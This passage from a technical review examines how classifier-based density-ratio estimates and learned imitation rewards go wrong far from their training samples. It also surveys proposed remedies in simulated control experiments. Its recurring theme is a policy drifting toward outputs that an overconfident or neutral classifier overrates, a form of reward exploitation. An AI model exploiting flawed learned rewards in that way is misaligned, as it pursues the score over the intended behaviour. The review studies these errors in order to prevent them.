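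A log ratio of 20 means that an output is about 500 million times more likely under the reference than under the policy. A 500-token answer reaches a divergence of 20 nats if the two models differ by an average of only 0.04 nats per token. The 20-nat limit is only a rule of thumb. When Choi and colleagues trained a binary classifier on two-dimensional normal distributions centred at (0,0) and (3,3), which are 9 nats apart, its log ratios were already noticeably inaccurate.

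Rhodes and colleagues demonstrate the problem in one dimension. Both distributions have mean 0, but the standard deviation is 10⁻⁶ for the reference and 1 for the policy. The true log ratio is approximately 13.8 − 5 × 10¹¹x². They fixed the constant at its true value, so the classifier had to learn only the curvature, and they found the best curvature by grid search. This meant that neither a wrong model nor poor optimisation could explain a bad result. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the curvature with the lowest loss was still far from the true one. Over the range of sample sizes they tried, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. Two other common loss functions failed in the same way.

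The policy samples push the fitted curvature up, but once the one closest to zero has a strongly negative logit, a higher curvature barely reduces the loss. Among 10,000 policy samples, the closest to zero is typically about 10⁻⁴ away, so by a rough calculation the fit settles near a curvature of 2 × 10⁹ instead of 5 × 10¹¹. Ten times as many samples bring the closest one ten times nearer and raise the fitted curvature a hundredfold. Each tenfold increase in data therefore removes about the same amount of error on a logarithmic scale.

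In the same calculation, the classifier is badly wrong right beside the reference's own data. At x = 2 × 10⁻⁵, 20 standard deviations from the reference's mean, the true log ratio is about −186 and the fitted logit is about +13, so the classifier overrates this region by about 200 nats. There is an 85 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 policy samples falls that close to zero. The KL divergence in this example is only 13.3 nats, so a divergence below 20 doesn't rule out such errors.

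In a second test, Rhodes and colleagues compared two distributions with up to 320 dimensions. One had dimensions arranged in pairs with a correlation of 0.8, and the other had fully independent dimensions. With 100,000 training samples, the single classifier became severely inaccurate once the true divergence between the distributions passed 20 nats.

### A chain of intermediate distributions

Their remedy is to replace one easy classification problem with several hard ones. They rename the reference p₀ and the policy pₘ, insert distributions p₁, p₂ and so on between them, and use the identity

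log(p₀/pₘ) = log(p₀/p₁) + log(p₁/p₂) + … + log(pₘ₋₁/pₘ).

Each sample from an intermediate distribution is a weighted sum of a reference sample and a policy sample, with more weight on the policy sample at each successive step. A separate classifier learns the log ratio between each pair of neighbouring distributions, and these log ratios add up to the log ratio between the policy and the reference. Neighbouring distributions overlap, so each classifier receives many samples that it can't label with confidence, and those samples determine the ratio it learns.

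In the one-dimensional problem, a chain of four classifiers gave a better estimate from 100 samples than a single classifier gave from 100,000. In 320 dimensions, the chain estimated a divergence of 80 nats accurately. A model of handwritten digits was also fitted by estimating the density ratio between the digit images and a simple normal distribution. With a single classifier, the model was hardly better than the normal distribution alone. The chain improved the log-likelihood by roughly 360 nats per image.

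Estimating the ratio at a point x requires every classifier in the chain to score x, although each was trained on only two neighbouring distributions. If x is a typical reference output, the last classifier has to extrapolate, because it was trained mostly on policy-like samples. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch in 2020 but had not found it harmful, and suggested that the weights shared between their classifiers might have helped.

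*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han et al., 2023) found that evaluating density-ratio classifiers away from their training samples could be very harmful. One experiment used two narrow normal distributions, centred at −1 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, and a chain of four classifiers trained between them. Each classifier was accurate on samples from its own training pair. On samples from the two end distributions, neither the classifiers' individual log ratios nor their sum matched the true values.

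Srivastava and colleagues replaced the chain with one multinomial classifier, which predicts whether each sample came from the reference, the policy, or an auxiliary distribution that overlaps both. If h₁ and h₂ are its scores for the reference and the policy, the optimal h₁ − h₂ equals log(p/q) wherever any of the distributions has positive probability. In one dimension, they used a Cauchy distribution as the auxiliary because its heavy tails put training samples in the gap between p and q and far beyond them.

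The table gives their estimates of the KL divergence, which are averages of the estimated log ratio over reference samples. The featurised method, which Choi and colleagues proposed, first passes all samples through an invertible network that maps them into a common, compact region.

| Dimensions | True value (nats) | Single classifier | Featurised | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
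| 1 | 200.3 | 21.7 | 14.9 | 136.1 | 203.3 |
| 1 | 355.8 | 20.2 | 14.2 | 208.1 | 360.4 |
| 40 | 20 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 18.8 |
| 40 | 100 | 29.0 | 13.9 | 34.0 | 120.0 |
| 160 | 40 | 21.5 | 12.9 | 34.1 | 38.7 |
| 160 | 136 | 24.9 | 13.7 | 69.3 | 133.6 |
| 320 | 80 | 23.5 | 9.2 | 72.9 | 87.8 |
| 320 | 240 | 24.9 | 10.5 | 100.2 | 217.1 |

When the true divergence is 40 nats or more, the single classifier's estimate stays between 20 and 29. The loss has its minimum at an infinite logit, but at a logit of 20 the loss and its gradient are already about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so training has effectively stopped. This probably explains why the logits in these experiments were far too small. The featurised method did no better. Srivastava and colleagues point out that an invertible map leaves the ratio unchanged, so it can't make the two distributions more similar.

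The multinomial results are much better, but they depend partly on a favourable choice of model. The scores in these experiments are quadratic functions of x, and the log ratio of two normal distributions is exactly quadratic, so a fit that is right where there are samples is right everywhere. The team also tried heavier-tailed distributions that a quadratic doesn't match, and the estimates stayed within about 10 per cent of the true divergence. But a KL estimate averages over the reference's samples only, so it can look accurate while the logit is badly wrong elsewhere. For the one-dimensional examples, the team plotted the log ratios from −12 to 12, and only the multinomial estimate followed the true curve throughout. Even the average error can be large, as in the estimate of 120 nats for a true value of 100.

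### Images, and the estimators of 2025 and 2026

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so researchers have to judge an estimated density ratio by indirect tests. Yadin, Elata and Michaeli (2024), in *Classification Diffusion Models*, showed that the telescoping chain, which works on handwritten digits, fails on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They then trained a single network to classify noisy photographs into about a thousand noise levels. The difference between two of its logits estimates the log ratio of the image densities at those two noise levels.

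With the classification loss alone, the logits were accurate near the true noise level but much too high for distant levels. The team added a second loss that fits the gradient of the logits to a target, which is known because the added noise is Gaussian. The classification loss fell only from 4.49 to 4.37, but the Fréchet inception distance of images generated by following the classifier's gradient fell from 329 to 7.56. (This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.) A classifier can therefore be close to the best achievable loss while its ratios are useless for generating images. The second loss can't be applied directly to a classifier that compares teacher and student text, because the correct gradient is unknown there.

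Several estimators from 2025 replace the chain with a continuous path from one distribution to the other. A network learns how fast the log density at x changes along the path, and adding up these changes gives the log ratio. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) tests this on normal distributions centred at 0 and 4 in every dimension, which are 8 nats apart per dimension. Its method was more accurate than an earlier method of the same type after the same number of training steps, and each step took about a third of the time. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) adds randomness to the paths so that the training samples cover a wider region between the distributions. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) mainly reduces the computation needed for evaluation, because it needs no numerical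 solver.

*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) recommends dividing p by the average of p and q instead of by q. With 1,000 samples from each of two one-dimensional normal distributions, a small network's estimate of p/q fell far below the true value where q was close to zero. The recommended ratio equals 2D, where D is the optimal classifier's probability, and is easier to estimate because it stays between 0 and 2. But small errors in it become large in the logit. For example, D = 0.999 and D = 0.999999 differ by 0.001, while their logits differ by 6.9.

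Two papers from October 2026 still treat the problem as open. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) notes that when two distributions are far apart, samples of one "say little about the other", and that the bridging methods all need samples from both. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) says the usual estimators are hard to scale to complicated, divergent distributions, even on outputs like those they trained on. It studies the average of log(p₀/p₁) over a third distribution, which may resemble neither p₀ nor p₁. If p₀ is the reference, p₁ the training policy and the third distribution the updated policy, this is the average reward an exact classifier would give the updated policy. The paper argues that this average should be easier to estimate than the ratio at every point, and it adapts existing estimators to estimate the average.

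The best estimators can recover divergences of 100 to 200 nats between simple synthetic distributions, usually to within 10 or 20 per cent. No one has made a comparable measurement for whole answers from a language model, though researchers could compute the true ratio if they had both models' probabilities.

### Confidence far from the data

Most of these experiments evaluate the classifier at points on or between the two distributions, and the exceptions are one-dimensional. A policy being optimised can move far beyond both distributions in many dimensions at once, and two lines of research reach conflicting conclusions about what a network does there.

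Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear: it divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and in each region its output is a linear function plus a constant. Now take an input x and scale it up, so that αx moves outwards along a ray from the origin as α grows. The regions are convex, which means that a ray can't leave a region and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. For a classifier with a single logit, the output from then on is

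ℓ(αx) = α(v·x) + a,

where the vector v and the constant a belong to that region. Unless v·x happens to be exactly zero, the logit goes to plus or minus infinity, and D goes to 1 or 0. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every ray, with any number of classes, on the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear part in any region.

The sign of v·x differs between rays. Along some rays, the classifier's predicted probability that the output came from the reference approaches 0, which does no harm. Along others, it approaches 1, and the reward given by the logit grows without limit.

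High confidence can be correct, however. In the previous section's example of N(0,1) and N(3,1), the true log ratio is a straight line that goes to infinity, and a ReLU network could match it perfectly. For two normal distributions with the same mean and different variances, the true log ratio grows with x², faster than any piecewise linear function. The theorem shows that a ReLU classifier's logits become extreme far from the training samples, but it does not establish whether the true ratio does too.

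The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues tested trained image classifiers by scaling up random noise images until the classifier was 99.9 per cent confident. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they moved the scaled images back into the permitted pixel range, at least 98.7 per cent still received more than 95 per cent confidence. The theorem does not cover language models, because attention and layer normalisation are not piecewise linear.

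Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They trained networks on eight datasets with three kinds of loss, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs, sketches and product reviews from a different source. The more easily a small classifier could tell the test inputs from the training inputs, the closer the network's predictions came to a constant. That constant was usually near the best prediction a network could make without using the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data.

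Kang and colleagues explain this pattern by looking at the network's internal features. The weights in each layer respond mostly to a few directions that the training inputs use. Features from unfamiliar inputs line up less well with those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer, leaving the contribution of the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant prediction, as expected. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, and they do not claim to know when the pattern will hold.

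Measurements by Hein and colleagues help reconcile the two results. They compared a network's average confidence in its predicted class on ordinary test images, on random noise, and on noise they had altered to raise that confidence. The alterations changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Test images | Random noise | Noise after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
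| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

A network's confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs that nobody selected, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but it is nearly total on inputs that a search selected for high confidence. Optimising a policy against a classifier is also a search for high scores, so a network's behaviour on typical unfamiliar inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour on the outputs that the policy will find, especially if the training algorithm can follow the classifier's gradient.

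### Why a neutral score can be attractive

Even a classifier that always reverts to a constant could reward a policy for leaving the sampled region. This is a deduction from Kang and colleagues' finding, and no work cited here reports it.

A balanced density-ratio classifier is trained on equal numbers of samples from each source, so its best constant prediction is D = 0.5, a logit of 0. Suppose the policy is still easy to recognise and its typical outputs have a logit of −5. An unfamiliar output with a logit of 0 then earns 5 nats more than a typical one. This happens even though the classifier isn't overconfident, since even odds are a reasonable prediction without any information.

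How far the policy shifts toward unfamiliar outputs depends on which other outputs it can reach. For example, a policy might produce outputs from an unfamiliar region once in 10,000 attempts, and the classifier might give them a logit of 0. If everything else within reach has a logit of −5, the optimal policy with a KL penalty raises the region's share to 1.5 per cent at λ = 1 and to 69 per cent at λ = 2. If the policy can also reach outputs that resemble the reference's, it favours those instead, because they have positive logits. At λ = 1 the region's share then stays at about one in 10,000, because a logit of 0 leaves an output's probability almost unchanged. A neutral default is therefore most dangerous early in training, when the policy can find unfamiliar outputs more easily than good ones.

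The size of the incentive depends on the reward function. Raising the logit from −5 to 0 increases the reward by 5 if the reward is the logit itself, by 4.3 if it is log D, and by only 0.69 if it is −log(1 − D). Changing the class balance doesn't help, because it shifts the default and correct logits by the same amount.

Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the loss so that the network's default output leads to a cautious decision. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible answer when classifying an image: 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If it had to make the same predictions for every image, the best ones were −3.5 for each class and 0 for declining. The network declined more often as the images became less like its training images. For a classifier used as a reward, the equivalent would be a low default score, which a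 balanced classifier doesn't have.

One way to lower a classifier's confidence away from its training samples is to add artificial negatives. Hein and colleagues did something similar when they added noise images to the training data, with all classes equally likely as the target. In their CIFAR-10 network, this reduced confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. But confidence was still 0.985 on images they found by searching near the noise for high confidence. It fell to 0.112 only when they also ran this search during training and trained on the resulting images. Even that network's confidence reached 0.999 when they scaled noise up by a median factor of 45.

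### What a limit on the slope can fix

Two common techniques restrict how quickly the logit can change as the input changes. A gradient penalty adds a term to the classifier's loss, such as

c · average of ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖²,

where ∇ₓℓ(x) is the gradient of the logit with respect to the input and c sets the strength. Some versions penalise the gradient's distance from a target length, often 1. The average runs over chosen points, usually training samples or random mixtures of a reference sample and a policy sample. The penalty therefore discourages steep slopes at those points and guarantees nothing elsewhere.

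Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. If the operations between layers don't stretch distances, as with ReLUs, the slope of the whole network is at most 1 everywhere, including where there are no samples. Software usually estimates the singular value, so the limit is approximate in practice.

Either technique stops the runaway growth on separable samples. In the example with m = 4, limiting the slope to K keeps w₁ from exceeding K for any sample, but the result is the correct log ratio only if K equals 8. With K = 1, a typical reference output gets a logit of 4 instead of 32. In a more extreme one-dimensional example from Rhodes and colleagues, the true log ratio drops from 13.8 to 0 within about five millionths of a unit, and a classifier with a slope of 1 would barely change over that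 distance. They also tried spectral normalisation in their model of handwritten digits, but it didn't seem to help in what they describe as preliminary tests.

A limit K on how fast the logit changes with distance also restricts extrapolation if it holds everywhere. If a policy sample has a logit of −5, an output at distance d from it can have a logit of at most −5 + Kd. This rules out high rewards very close to that sample, but the guarantee weakens quickly in high dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 5.5. With K = 1, the limit then allows the logit to rise from −5 to above 0. For text, distance is measured between the vectors that represent the tokens, and replacing one token can move the output a large distance.

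A logit that rises gently into an unsampled region can satisfy a slope limit and still lead the policy there. Hein and colleagues' theorem still applies to a ReLU network with a slope limit, although the logit becomes extreme only farther from the training data. The limit also does not prevent the score from reverting to neutral, because a constant function has a slope of zero. Unlike a gradient penalty, the gradient loss of Yadin and colleagues constrains the gradient's direction as well as its length, because it trains the gradient towards a known correct value.

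## Experiments in simulated control

The density experiments measured a classifier's errors with no policy acting on them. In simulated control, an agent such as a walking robot or a car receives a reward from the classifier at every step. The classifier's input is either a state and an action or two successive states. Each action affects which states come next, so an agent can gradually leave the sampled region over many steps.

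Researchers can't calculate the true log ratio in most of these tasks, and they usually report only how well the agent performs. Performance can drop because of an overrated region, but also because of a classifier that changes faster than the agent can adapt, overfitting to a few demonstrations, or demonstrations that leave out situations the agent will face.

### A task with a known answer

In *Random Expert Distillation*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019) used a task small enough to plot the learned reward. The state s is a random number between −1 and 1, and the agent chooses the action −1 or 1. The true reward is their product, so the expert always matches the sign of s. The team gave 5, 10, 50 or 100 expert examples to several imitation methods, including Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses a refreshed classifier.

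When the classifier had far more parameters than the task needed, it gradually overfitted the examples and gave arbitrary rewards in part of the state–action space. GAIL still reached the expert's policy with every number of examples tested, but it was slower than the team's own method, Random Expert Distillation (RED), which uses a fixed reward.

For an agent that acts at random, the ideal classifier's output D is 2/3 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. Once the agent has learned the task, D is 0.5 for the right action, and the wrong action appears in neither the examples nor the agent's data, so half of the state–action space is off-support. Small datasets also leave gaps among the right actions. The widest gap covers 41 per cent of the range of states on average with five random examples, and 5 per cent with 100. In such a gap, the training data include the agent's correct actions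 as negatives, with no positives to balance them. The plotted reward shows that errors exist but doesn't separate these causes.

The errors probably did little harm because the agent could not seek them out. Each new state is random, regardless of earlier actions, so an error matters only if it reverses the ranking of the two actions in the same state. If it does, the agent starts taking the wrong action, and the next refresh adds these wrong actions to the negatives. In a task where actions affect the next state, an agent could travel to states where the reward is too high.

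Wang and colleagues also tested a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles on a straight track after a single human demonstration. GAIL drove an average distance of 795 before a collision, out of a possible 7,485. All the methods started from a policy that directly copied the demonstration. That policy alone reached 1,033, so training against the classifier made the driving worse. The team saw the car lose its ability to avoid an obstacle after a classifier update. RED reached 4,825, but it also had a penalty for ending a run in an unfamiliar state, which GAIL lacked. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effects of the changing classifier, the severe shortage of demonstrations and the difference in penalties.

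### Rewards plotted in a maze, and a paused policy

*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) compares its frozen reward with that of Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a 2021 method that trains simulated characters on motion-capture recordings using a classifier that is updated during training. The comparison uses a two-dimensional maze where the agent has to reach a target, and the expert's paths follow an L-shaped corridor instead of going straight there. For one fixed position, the researchers plotted the reward of every move the agent could make next, at several stages of training. AMP's reward was uneven and kept changing, while NEAR's was smooth and constant.

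Some of that change is correct, because the true log ratio, log p − log q, changes whenever the policy does. If an agent doubles how often it makes a move, the correct logit for that move falls by 0.69. The maze plots therefore combine changes in the true log ratio with any extrapolation error, and they don't show how much each contributes.

In a second experiment, Diwan and colleagues trained AMP on a humanoid walking task for 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then paused the policy and continued to train the classifier, so that the classifier no longer had to adapt to a changing policy. The rewards for the fixed policy's motions still varied widely between simulation runs, but they varied less the longer the policy had trained before the pause. Diwan and colleagues plotted these rewards but did not state a variance. They explain the narrower spread by saying that an improving policy produces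 fewer motions outside the regions that the classifier has learned.

Pausing the policy's updates makes that explanation hard to test. The classifier keeps training on the fixed policy's motions during the pause, so new motions from that policy fall in a region with many negative examples. Even an exact log ratio would vary from one motion to another. The experiment shows that AMP's reward is noisy even when the policy is fixed, but most of that noise probably arises inside the sampled region.

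In another test, the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to the expert's transitions and recorded the classifier's output. The average output fell with distance from the real data, as a designer would want, but the standard deviation was large compared with the average at every distance. An agent that searches for high scores could find transitions far from the data that still score highly, as Hein and colleagues' searches did with images. However, many of the altered transitions may be physically impossible, in which case no agent could exploit them.

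Diwan and colleagues also paused the policy and retrained the classifier against it. Even after the policy had trained on 5 million samples, the classifier separated the two sources perfectly within 75 iterations, and its output for the agent's motions fell towards zero. This is the density-chasm problem described in the previous section, and it leaves the agent with a nearly constant reward if D is used as the reward. Diwan and colleagues concede that it is unclear why adversarial methods still perform about as well as theirs.

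### A frozen reward in a changed environment

A more direct test would freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came close to this. The classifier in this method has the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the agent's own probability of taking action a in state s, and f is a learned function. Since the formula already contains the agent's probabilities, f can in principle describe the expert alone. Arnob kept the part of f that scores single states and used it as the reward in altered environments, without any demonstrations.

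In one environment, the agent had learned to go around a wall on the left and now had to pass it on the right. The new policy completed the task, but its results varied greatly between runs. Starting episodes from points along an expert's path improved the results and reduced the variation, so part of the difficulty lay in exploration rather than the reward. In the other environment, a four-legged robot had learned to run and was then tested with two of its legs shrunk and disabled. Training on the frozen reward failed. Arnob considers this inconclusive, because earlier researchers had retrained the same robot successfully with a related method, and its particular proportions may have helped them.

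Freezing the reward keeps it from changing while the policy trains. But both tests also change the physics or the route, so the policy could fail either because the reward is wrong in states the classifier never saw or because the task has become harder to learn.

### Weighting the reward by the expert's support

RED doesn't use a classifier. It trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose random weights stay fixed, on the expert's state–action pairs. The trained network's squared error, E, becomes small on those pairs and usually stays large on unfamiliar ones. The reward is exp(−kE), with the constant k set so that most of the expert's pairs score close to 1. Unfamiliar pairs tend to score close to 0. This isn't guaranteed, since the trained network could in theory learn to match the fixed one everywhere, but Wang and colleagues didn't see that happen.

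A fixed reward of this kind depends heavily on how densely the demonstrations cover the task. With four complete demonstrations of Hopper, a one-legged robot that must hop forwards, RED scored 3,626, about the same as GAIL. In *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020) kept only every twentieth pair, about 200 in total, and RED's score fell to 1,057. GAIL reached 3,827 with the same reduced data. Here it helps that GAIL's classifier can generalise between samples.

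The team's new method, SAIL, multiplies two rewards: the classifier's output D, which lies between 0 and 1, and the RED score. If the classifier wrongly gives D = 0.99 to a pair far from every demonstration and the RED score there is 0.01, the agent receives only 0.0099. Because neither reward exceeds 1, their product can't exceed either of them, so the RED score limits any overestimate by the classifier. It can't correct an underestimate, and it reduces the reward for sensible actions in situations that no demonstration covers. The team reports that adding the two rewards worked noticeably worse in preliminary experiments.

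The table shows scores on four simulated robots. Each is an average over 50 runs of the best policy from five training attempts.

| Reward | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED score | 1,057 | −0.2 | 1,006 | 6,012 |
| −log(1 − D) | 3,827 | 4,605 | 1,013 | 8,781 |
| D | 3,811 | 4,510 | 3,413 | 10,133 |
| RED score × −log(1 − D) | 3,825 | 4,748 | 3,330 | 9,293 |
| RED score × D | 3,812 | 4,632 | 4,176 | 10,590 |
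| Expert | 3,778 | 4,160 | 4,821 | 10,413 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the weighting made little difference. On Ant, the classifier's usual reward failed and the weighted version succeeded, but about three quarters of the gain came from replacing −log(1 − D) with D, which needs no estimate of support. This replacement limits the reward from an extreme logit, wherever it occurs. The support score helped most clearly on Humanoid, where the robot occasionally fell without it. Adding the score reduced the standard deviation between runs from 1,859 to 52.

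SAIL was also more reliable at landing a simulated spacecraft after 10 human demonstrations. When the team stopped episodes from ending at a crash or a landing, SAIL scored 257, while the two unweighted classifier rewards scored 170 and −69. (These two scores are swapped between the main text and the appendix.) Agents trained on the unweighted rewards often hovered over the landing site. This is the reward-sign problem that Orsini and colleagues describe, and it would arise even with a perfectly accurate classifier. None of the SAIL experiments measures the classifier's errors away from the demonstrations, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from correcting them.

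### Replacing the classifier with a noise-smoothed energy function

NEAR's reward comes from an energy function, a network that assigns each transition a single number. In Diwan and colleagues' version, a higher number means the transition is closer to the expert's data. Before the agent starts learning, they add Gaussian noise to the expert's transitions at 50 levels, with standard deviations from 20 down to 0.01. They train the network so that its gradient points from each noisy transition back towards the original. As in Yadin and colleagues' classifier, the noise supplies training samples away from the data for which the correct direction is known.

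The agent begins with the reward for the strongest noise, which is informative over the widest region. Once the agent's average reward rises by a set percentage, the algorithm switches to the reward for weaker noise, which is concentrated more closely around the expert's motions. If the average falls far enough, the algorithm switches back.

The experiments compared NEAR with AMP on six motions, with five training runs each. The pose error is the distance between the character's joints and the expert's, so lower is better.

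| Motion | Recorded clips | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Closer to the expert's smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 | NEAR |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 | NEAR |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 | NEAR |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | AMP |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 | NEAR |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | AMP |

AMP had a lower pose error than NEAR on four of the six motions, including all three with fewer than 19 clips. With an added reward for reaching a target, NEAR received more reward than AMP when walking (2.75 against 2.23) and running (1.74 against −0.15), but slightly less when the character also had to punch the target (3.60 against 3.85). Diwan and colleagues attribute NEAR's weak results on single clips to the difficulty of learning a whole distribution from so little data, whereas a classifier only has to separate two sources.

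The smoothness results should be read with some caution, because a character that hardly moves is smooth. In the mummy walk, NEAR matched the expert's smoothness almost exactly while moving at less than half the expert's speed. One possible reason is that NEAR's reward estimates the reference's log density, not a log ratio, and so has no −log q term. An agent can therefore keep gaining reward by repeating the expert's most common transitions, even when it already does so more often than the expert.

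An ablation in the same work is relevant to the claim that changing rewards make adversarial training unstable. The team fixed the noise strength, which kept the energy function constant, but still rescaled the reward against the agent's recent returns. The pose error for walking was 0.49, and its standard deviation between training runs was 0.22, compared with 0.07 for AMP. A stationary reward therefore didn't make the outcome more consistent. Fixing the noise also raised the error on the crane pose from 0.94 to 1.38.

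This method leaves a region unsampled too, because with weak noise the training samples lie close to the expert's data. Farther away, the network again extrapolates. At these noise levels, the agent's return often dropped just after a switch to a new energy function. Diwan and colleagues explain that some of the agent's motions then fall outside the region where the new function is well defined.

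### Gradient penalties in imitation learning

A gradient penalty, which discourages steep slopes in the classifier's output, is the most widely tested of these remedies. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, claim that the reward's slope must be limited near any given point when the algorithm learns off-policy, that is, from the stored experience of earlier versions of the policy. They also derive what this limit implies for the value function, the agent's estimate of future reward, and report that imitation improves when training satisfies the limit consistently.

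A year later, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks with seven ways of regularising the classifier. They also varied dozens of other choices, so that an option wouldn't look good merely because the other settings suited it. Explicit regularisation mattered only for the humanoid and for harder tasks. Spectral normalisation was the best method overall, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps its weights small, often did as well as a gradient penalty.

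The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Blondé and colleagues make a claim about the reward's slope, while Orsini and colleagues tested techniques, several of which could keep the slope moderate as a side effect. Orsini's team found that the best learning rate for the classifier was sometimes 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's, and that it interacted strongly with the choice of regulariser. On separable samples, a slowly trained classifier would have smaller logits and gentler slopes even without a penalty.

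Dropout and weight decay are standard ways to reduce overfitting, and neither specifically targets the space between expert and policy samples. Their success suggests that much of the benefit of a gradient penalty in these tasks comes from reducing overfitting to the 11 demonstrations, not from better extrapolation. The results of capping large rewards also support this explanation. Capping gave small gains for −log(1 − D) and none for log D or the logit, but it should have helped more if a few enormous overestimates had been misleading the agents. It did help considerably with a fourth reward, −ℓ exp(ℓ), whose exponential term can turn a moderate error in the logit into a huge one. However, a cap doesn't correct the ranking of outputs, so moderate overestimates could still have misled the agents.

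The study also found that results from artificial experts did not reliably predict results from human ones. The logit was the best reward when the demonstrations came from other trained agents, but −log(1 − D) was better when they came from humans. Most of the evidence in this section comes from artificial experts, so it may not apply to human demonstrations.

Orsini and colleagues started some agents from a policy that already copied the expert, and that policy usually got worse quickly at the start of training. They blame the classifier and the value network, both of which started with random weights. The classifier's part in this is an extrapolation error, since no training had yet constrained the reward anywhere, but the experiment doesn't separate the two networks' contributions.

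### New states that score too low

In skill discovery, classifiers make the opposite error. An agent receives a random label, the skill, at the start of each episode and has no other task than to behave recognisably differently for each one. A classifier tries to identify the skill from the states that the agent visits, and the reward is

log c(z|s) − log(1/N),

where c(z|s) is the classifier's probability for the correct skill z in state s, and N is the number of skills. With eight skills and logarithms to base 2, the reward is 3 bits for a certain and correct identification and 0 for a uniform guess. If the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 1 per cent, the reward is −3.6 bits.

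*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) points out that this reward discourages exploration. When the agent reaches a new state, the classifier has no data from it and is likely to guess badly. The agent therefore loses reward, even if only one skill ever leads to that state and a classifier trained on it could easily identify the skill.

This error has a definite direction on average. Let t(z) be the true share of each skill among visits to a state, and c(z) the classifier's estimate. Then

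Σ t(z) log c(z) ≤ Σ t(z) log t(z),

and the difference between the two sides is the KL divergence of t from c. Any error therefore lowers the average reward, because the classifier and the agent are cooperating on the same prediction. The logit of a density-ratio classifier has no such upper limit, so errors there can go either way.

Whether unfamiliar states attract or repel an agent depends on the reward it earns in familiar ones. A neutral guess from the classifier can attract an agent that still imitates badly. But an agent that already has distinct skills earns close to 3 bits in familiar states, and it loses nearly all of that in a new state where the classifier's guess is neutral.

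Strouse and colleagues correct for this with an ensemble of classifiers, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They calculate the skill reward from the classifiers' average prediction, then add a bonus equal to the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose there are two skills and two classifiers, one giving probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.1 and 0.9. The average prediction is even and has an entropy of 1 bit, while each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the bonus is 0.53 bits. If both classifiers give even odds because the two skills visit the same state, the bonus is zero. The bonus therefore rewards the agent for reaching states with little data, without rewarding skills that overlap. As the agent returns to a state, the classifiers come to agree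 and the bonus disappears.

The method works only if the networks disagree where they have no data. If they all revert to the same constant, as Kang and colleagues' findings suggest they would for many unfamiliar inputs, the bonus is zero there too and the new state remains underrated.

In a small grid world and 57 Atari games, agents learned more skills with the bonus than without it, and more than with general-purpose exploration bonuses. The main measure was the effective number of skills, 2 to the power of the average reward in bits. This measure can't separate the effect of underrating new states from that of other obstacles to exploration, and the classifiers were changing throughout. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) used the same bonus for an agent that also imitates recorded motions. *Learning to Discover Skills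 through Guidance* (2023) argues that once some skills have reached a set of states, the classifiers agree there and the bonus no longer encourages the remaining skills to explore.

### When the classifier supplies a penalty

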